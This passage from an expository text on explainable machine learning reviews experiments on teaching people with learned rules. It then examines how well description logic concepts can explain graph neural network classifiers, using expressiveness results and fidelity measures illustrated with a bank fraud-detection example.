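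In 1988, Donald Michie proposed "ultra-strong" machine learning as a standard for systems that can teach. A strong learner expresses what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong one also improves people's performance beyond what they achieve by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the chemistry experiment as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. Every learner that returns an ALC concept is strong in this sense, but only experiments with people can show whether it is ultra-strong.

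### When learned rules do not help

Later experiments had less encouraging results. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues used learned rules to teach people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Three early trials with the ordinary game had shown no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played it well. The main comparison with the disguised game involved 58 online participants, half of whom saw explanations based on the rules.

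| Position | Learned rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | none found |
| Win in two moves | Create two threats and leave the opponent with none | better play (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Create one threat, then reach a two-move win whatever the reply | worse play (p = 0.005) |

The researchers explain this with a "cognitive window". An explanation can do harm if it is too complex to learn, because people then remember only part of it. It gives no benefit if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly, which is why the shortest rule did not help. The rule for winning in two moves helped because counting threats is easier than imagining every reply.

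These results give some support for keeping rules short, but the positions with longer rules were also harder to play, so the experiment does not separate the effect of rule length from that of task difficulty. The researchers also used the same small trials to estimate how much people could learn and to observe the harm, so the theory still needs testing on new data.

The order in which people learn the parts of a definition also matters. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without programming experience to merge two sorted lists and to sort an unsorted one. Those who learned merging first became better at sorting than those who learned sorting first. A long concept may therefore be easier to learn if its parts have names and people learn the simpler parts first. Adding a name is not always enough, though, as the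 helper name in the family programs shows.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) compared short and long explanations of the same learned strategy in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. They taught 144 people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Some saw short explanations written by experts, some saw longer ones that language models had written from a learned program, and others saw none. The planned analysis found no significant differences between the groups, either on circuits or on two related tasks.

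In a separate analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first question, the short explanations improved performance on circuits but the long ones did not. This analysis was exploratory and the group was small, and the explanations differed in who wrote them as well as in length. Still, language models acting as judges had rated the longer style above the concise templates used in earlier teaching experiments. This is a reason not to use ratings, whether by people or by models, as a substitute for testing what readers can do.

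### From rules to description logic concepts

All these experiments used rules or logic programs, so applying their results to ALC concepts is an inference. The inference is most reasonable for concepts such as Business ⊓ Frozen, which list conditions as the crowdsourced rules do, and for chains such as ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal, which resemble the grandparent program. It is weaker for concepts with "all", because neither the crowdsourced rules nor the family programs tested whether readers understand that "all" is true when there is nothing to check. ALC concepts cannot refer to themselves, so the difficulty of "ancestor" does not arise unless an ontology introduces it.

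A preference for longer rules does not justify returning very long concepts. The rules in each mushroom pair differed by only one to five conditions, while some learners return definitions with thousands of symbols. Short concepts also need fewer examples for a generalisation guarantee, regardless of which rules readers prefer.

Muggleton and colleagues' method would work for concepts too. A researcher could show people ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal, ask whether it is true of b2, and count the mistakes. The same people could then try the repaired version, ∃pays.⊤ ⊓ ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal. It is longer but closer to what "all" suggests in ordinary English, so they might well make fewer mistakes with it.

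## Can a learned concept explain a neural classifier?

An organisation that relies on a neural network can use a concept learner to describe the network rather than replace it. The network classifies a set of objects, and the learner takes those the network accepts as positive examples and the rest as negative. The learned concept then serves as an explanation of the network. Its fidelity is the share of objects it classifies the same way as the network.

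A network can label millions of accounts, including invented ones, whereas investigators can examine only a limited number. This makes it practical to use learning algorithms that select which examples to have labelled. But these algorithms work on the assumption that some concept in the description logic matches the labels exactly, which may not hold for a network's labels.

### Message passing and counting

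Graph neural networks are the neural classifiers most likely to match a learned concept, because both work on the same kind of data. In each layer, an aggregation function combines the lists of numbers at a node's neighbours, for example by adding them up, and a combination function uses the result to update the node's own list. This is called message passing. After five layers, a node's numbers depend only on what lies within five links of it.

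Evaluating a concept from the inside out works in much the same way. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let clip(x) be x limited to the range from 0 to 1. If c and d are the numbers for the concepts C and D, a network can compute larger concepts like this:

| Concept | Number for each account |
|---|---|
| ¬C | 1 − c |
| C ⊓ D | clip(c + d − 1) |
| (≥ n pays.C) | clip(sum of c over the account's payees − (n − 1)) |

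For example, account a5 pays two businesses, so (≥ 2 pays.Business) gives it clip(2 − 1) = 1. Account a1 pays one business, so it gets clip(1 − 1) = 0. A network can compute any concept in ALCQ, which is ALC with counting, by reserving one number for each part of the concept.

Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, use this construction to prove half of an influential theorem. It states that if a classifier can be written in first-order logic, some message-passing network computes it exactly when some ALCQ concept expresses it. The theorem has these conditions:

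- Links have no direction, and every node has exactly one colour.
- The number of layers is fixed and does not depend on the graph.
- Nodes receive information only from their neighbours, so there is no global readout.
- The network and the formula agree on every node of every possible graph.

The bank's payments do have a direction, but the construction in the table works for them too.

The other half of the theorem holds whatever aggregation and combination functions the network uses. For example, ALCQ cannot express the classifier "is red, and there is a green node somewhere in the graph", and no such network with L layers can compute it, however large L is. In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, the right answer for the first node is "no". Turning the last node green changes the right answer to "yes", but that node is L + 1 links away, too far to affect the network's answer for the first node.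 The proof for all such classifiers needs much deeper results from logic.

### Why a trained network may not equal a short concept

The theorem covers only classifiers that first-order logic can express, but networks can also compute others. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) gives the example "has more p-neighbours than q-neighbours". A network can compute this by adding 1 for each p-neighbour and subtracting 1 for each q-neighbour, but no first-order formula expresses it, so no ALCQ concept does either.

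A logic with arithmetic can describe such networks. Nunn and colleagues show how to turn a network of the kind they study into an equivalent formula in polynomial time. One formula in their worked example has the form

x₁ + 2x₂ − 3n₁ + 4n₂ + 5 ≥ 1,

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the node has the first or second label and 0 otherwise, and n₁ and n₂ count the neighbours with each label. The numbers are the network's own weights, so the formula is no easier to read than the network.

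Even when an ALCQ concept is equivalent to a network, the shortest such concept may be long. For example, a network can flag accounts that have at least five of ten warning labels using ten equal weights and a threshold, but a list of the sufficient combinations has 252 clauses, one for each choice of five labels.

Barceló and colleagues showed that networks with a global readout can compute every formula of C², first-order logic with two variables and counting, and asked whether these are the only logical formulas such networks can compute. Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, proved that they are not. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* shows that every network that stops counting identical neighbours beyond some limit has an equivalent first-order formula. Such networks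 cannot make comparisons like "more p than q".

Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026) show in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that some networks have an equivalent formula that uses only "and", "or" and "some". A network has such a formula, whatever its architecture, if adding nodes, labels or links, or merging nodes, never turns its "yes" into a "no". Knowing this about a network would be valuable, although the formula may still be very long.

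### Searching for an explanation

Köhler and Heindorf (2024) search for EL concepts that explain a graph neural network. They use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates, extends each one and repeats. They compare two ways of scoring a candidate. The first builds several graphs that satisfy the concept, runs the network on them and combines its outputs. For ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal, the simplest such graph is a chain of two payments ending at a criminal. The second measures the concept's fidelity on a separate set of real nodes.

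The two scores can favour different concepts. The first is high if the network accepts the nodes that satisfy the concept, even if it also accepts many others for other reasons. It may also be high for unrealistic graphs, since a network that sums over a node's neighbours can give a very high output to a node with far more neighbours than any in the data. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) reduces the second problem by generating graphs that resemble the training data, but its explanation is still the single graph with the highest output. Fidelity is lower both when the concept includes nodes the network rejects and when it excludes nodes the network accepts, but it covers only the kinds of nodes in the validation set.

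Restricting the search to EL also limits which concepts it can find. Suppose a network flags an account if it pays at least two accounts that each pay a criminal. ALCQ can express this as (≥ 2 pays.∃pays.Criminal). EL cannot express "at least two", and its concept ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal also includes accounts with only one such payee.

One of Köhler and Heindorf's test datasets contains house-shaped motifs, which are squares with a triangular roof. The node at the top of the roof has two neighbours that are linked to each other. EL and ALCQ cannot express that link because they cannot refer back to an earlier object. Message passing cannot detect it in general either. A network that seems to recognise houses must therefore be using other features, such as labels and numbers of neighbours, and a concept can describe those.

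Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *EDGE*, tested two learners with richer languages, CELOE and EvoLearner. They trained both on a network's answers for three real datasets, about researchers, molecules and rocks, and measured agreement with the network on test objects. "Constant answer" is the agreement a learner would get by always giving the network's more common answer, calculated from the published precision and recall.

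| Dataset | Constant answer | CELOE | EvoLearner | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFB (researchers) | 57% | 74% | 67% | 90% |
| Mutag (molecules) | 66% | 68% | 69% | 76% |
| BGS (rocks) | 64% | 49% | 54% | 70% |

The concepts are poor explanations of these networks. For the rocks, they agree with the network less often than always answering "no" would. PGExplainer does better, but it marks the important part of the graph for each object separately and does not produce one rule for all of them. The learners may have missed better concepts, since they ran for only about one minute on the first two datasets and six minutes on the third.

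On the molecules, EvoLearner's concepts matched the true labels (72%) slightly more often than they matched the network's predictions (69%), although EvoLearner had learned only from those predictions. A simplified copy of a network can lose some of the network's mistakes, which is welcome if the copy is used as a classifier. But an explanation of the network should include those mistakes.

### Formulas over learned patterns

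Other methods build formulas from patterns they find themselves. GLGExplainer, the method in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, first uses PGExplainer to extract the important parts of each graph. It sorts these subgraphs into a few clusters, then trains a small network to reproduce the original network's predictions from the clusters present in each graph. The small network is designed so that a Boolean formula can be read from it.

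In one test, the graphs could contain a house, a wheel and a grid, and the correct answer was "yes" if exactly two of the three were present. The trained network wrongly answered "yes" for every training graph that contained all three. GLGExplainer's formula revealed this error because it also gave "yes" for graphs with all three. GLGExplainer's average fidelity on test graphs was 96% for this dataset and 81% for the molecules in Mutagenicity.

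These figures describe a formula about clusters, but a reader sees only one typical subgraph for each cluster. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how well the displayed subgraphs reproduce the network's answers when a program searches for them in each graph. By this measure, GLGExplainer's fidelity was 31% on the shapes and 39% on Mutagenicity, partly because graphs that match the rules for both classes or for neither count as errors. The paper's own method, also called LogicXGNN, scored 83% and 81%. It defines each pattern by the exact shape of a node's surroundings and by whether certain numbers inside the network exceed a threshold, then uses decision trees to express the patterns in terms of the input.

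The stricter measure can also be misleading. On another dataset of molecules, a method called GraphTrail scored 50% even though all its subgraphs were chemically invalid. The subgraphs matched no molecule, so the rule always gave the same answer, which was right for one of the two equally weighted classes. Concepts written in the database's own names avoid the gap between clusters and displayed examples, because the reader sees the same formula that the program evaluates.

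Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, argue that whole subgraphs contain details that do not affect the network's answer. They work with a simplified type of graph neural network. For each answer, they compute a minimal set of facts about nodes that is enough to determine it, then learn rules from these sets. They report compact rules with high fidelity.

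### What 95% fidelity leaves open

Suppose a bank has 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are cleared. Its network flags the 200 accounts that satisfy ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal and has also learned to flag all 50 cleared accounts. The concept agrees with the network on the other 950 accounts, so its fidelity is 95%.

As before, a reasoner can prove from the bank's ontology that the concept is never true of a cleared account. The proof is correct, but it applies only to the concept. The network flags every cleared account, so anyone who took the concept as a description of the network would wrongly conclude that the network never flags one.

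The remaining 5% can also include most of the cases that matter. Suppose instead that the network flags 40 accounts and the concept is true of 30, with only 10 in common. They differ on 50 accounts, so the fidelity is again 95%, but the concept covers only a quarter of the accounts the network flags. The concept ⊥, which is true of nothing, would have a higher fidelity of 96%.

A formula can agree with a network on most nodes and still be the wrong explanation of it. Barceló and colleagues trained networks without a readout to compute "is red, and there is a blue node somewhere in the graph", which no such network can compute. On new random graphs of the same size as the training graphs, a five-layer network still agreed with the formula on 95% of nodes, whereas always answering "no" would give about 80%. The formula therefore has 95% fidelity as an explanation of that network, even though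 it depends on nodes anywhere in the graph and the network cannot use anything more than five links away.

A concept that agrees with the network on every account in a sample may still disagree with it on others. If the two match on all of 1,000 fresh random accounts, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most 0.3% of all accounts. In a bank with a million accounts, that could be as many as 3,000. The estimate also does not cover kinds of account the bank has not yet seen.

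The disagreements are useful because the bank can run the learner again on them. In the first example, the concept Cleared describes exactly the 50 accounts on which the network and the original concept disagree. Adding it gives a better explanation, ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal ⊔ Cleared, which exposes the fault.

### Rules that hold for every database

One can try to prove that a rule is sound for a network instead of measuring how well the two agree. A rule is sound if the network accepts everything the rule covers in every possible database. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) study networks in which each node averages its neighbours' numbers and no weight is negative. They show that running such a network once on a tiny database is enough to decide whether a simple rule is sound.

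Their results also show that no network of this kind can compute the bank's concept, ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal, exactly, although one with sums and clipping can. Suppose one of these networks flags every account that satisfies the concept. It must then flag an account that pays b1 and a million unlabelled accounts that pay nobody. The average over that account's payees is almost the same as it would be without b1. Adding more of these unlabelled payees brings the two averages as close as we like, and it follows from Morris and Horrocks's theorem that the network must flag every account that pays anyone.

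In their experiments, some networks with good test results had sound rules that made no sense. A network answers "yes" to every input that satisfies a sound rule, but it may also answer "yes" to other inputs, so the rule may be only part of an explanation. Proving that the network accepts nothing else is a problem of neural network verification.

### Using the concept as the classifier

If the bank flags accounts with ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal instead of a neural classifier, fidelity is no longer an issue. The concept may still flag the wrong people, but the proof about cleared accounts now applies to the bank's decisions, as long as its data satisfy the ontology.

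Some recent work on graphs takes this route or part of it. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) replaces the network with a model made of logical rules about nodes and their surroundings. *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026) keeps the network but has it score each of a set of graph patterns, and computes the answer from a weighted sum of a few of these scores. A reader can inspect the weighted sum, but a neural network still produces the scores, so the reader has to trust that a high score means the pattern is present.

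A bank with a concept of 95% fidelity could also replace the network with the concept. The two would classify only 50 of its 1,000 accounts differently, and investigators could examine those 50 to see which classifier is right about each.
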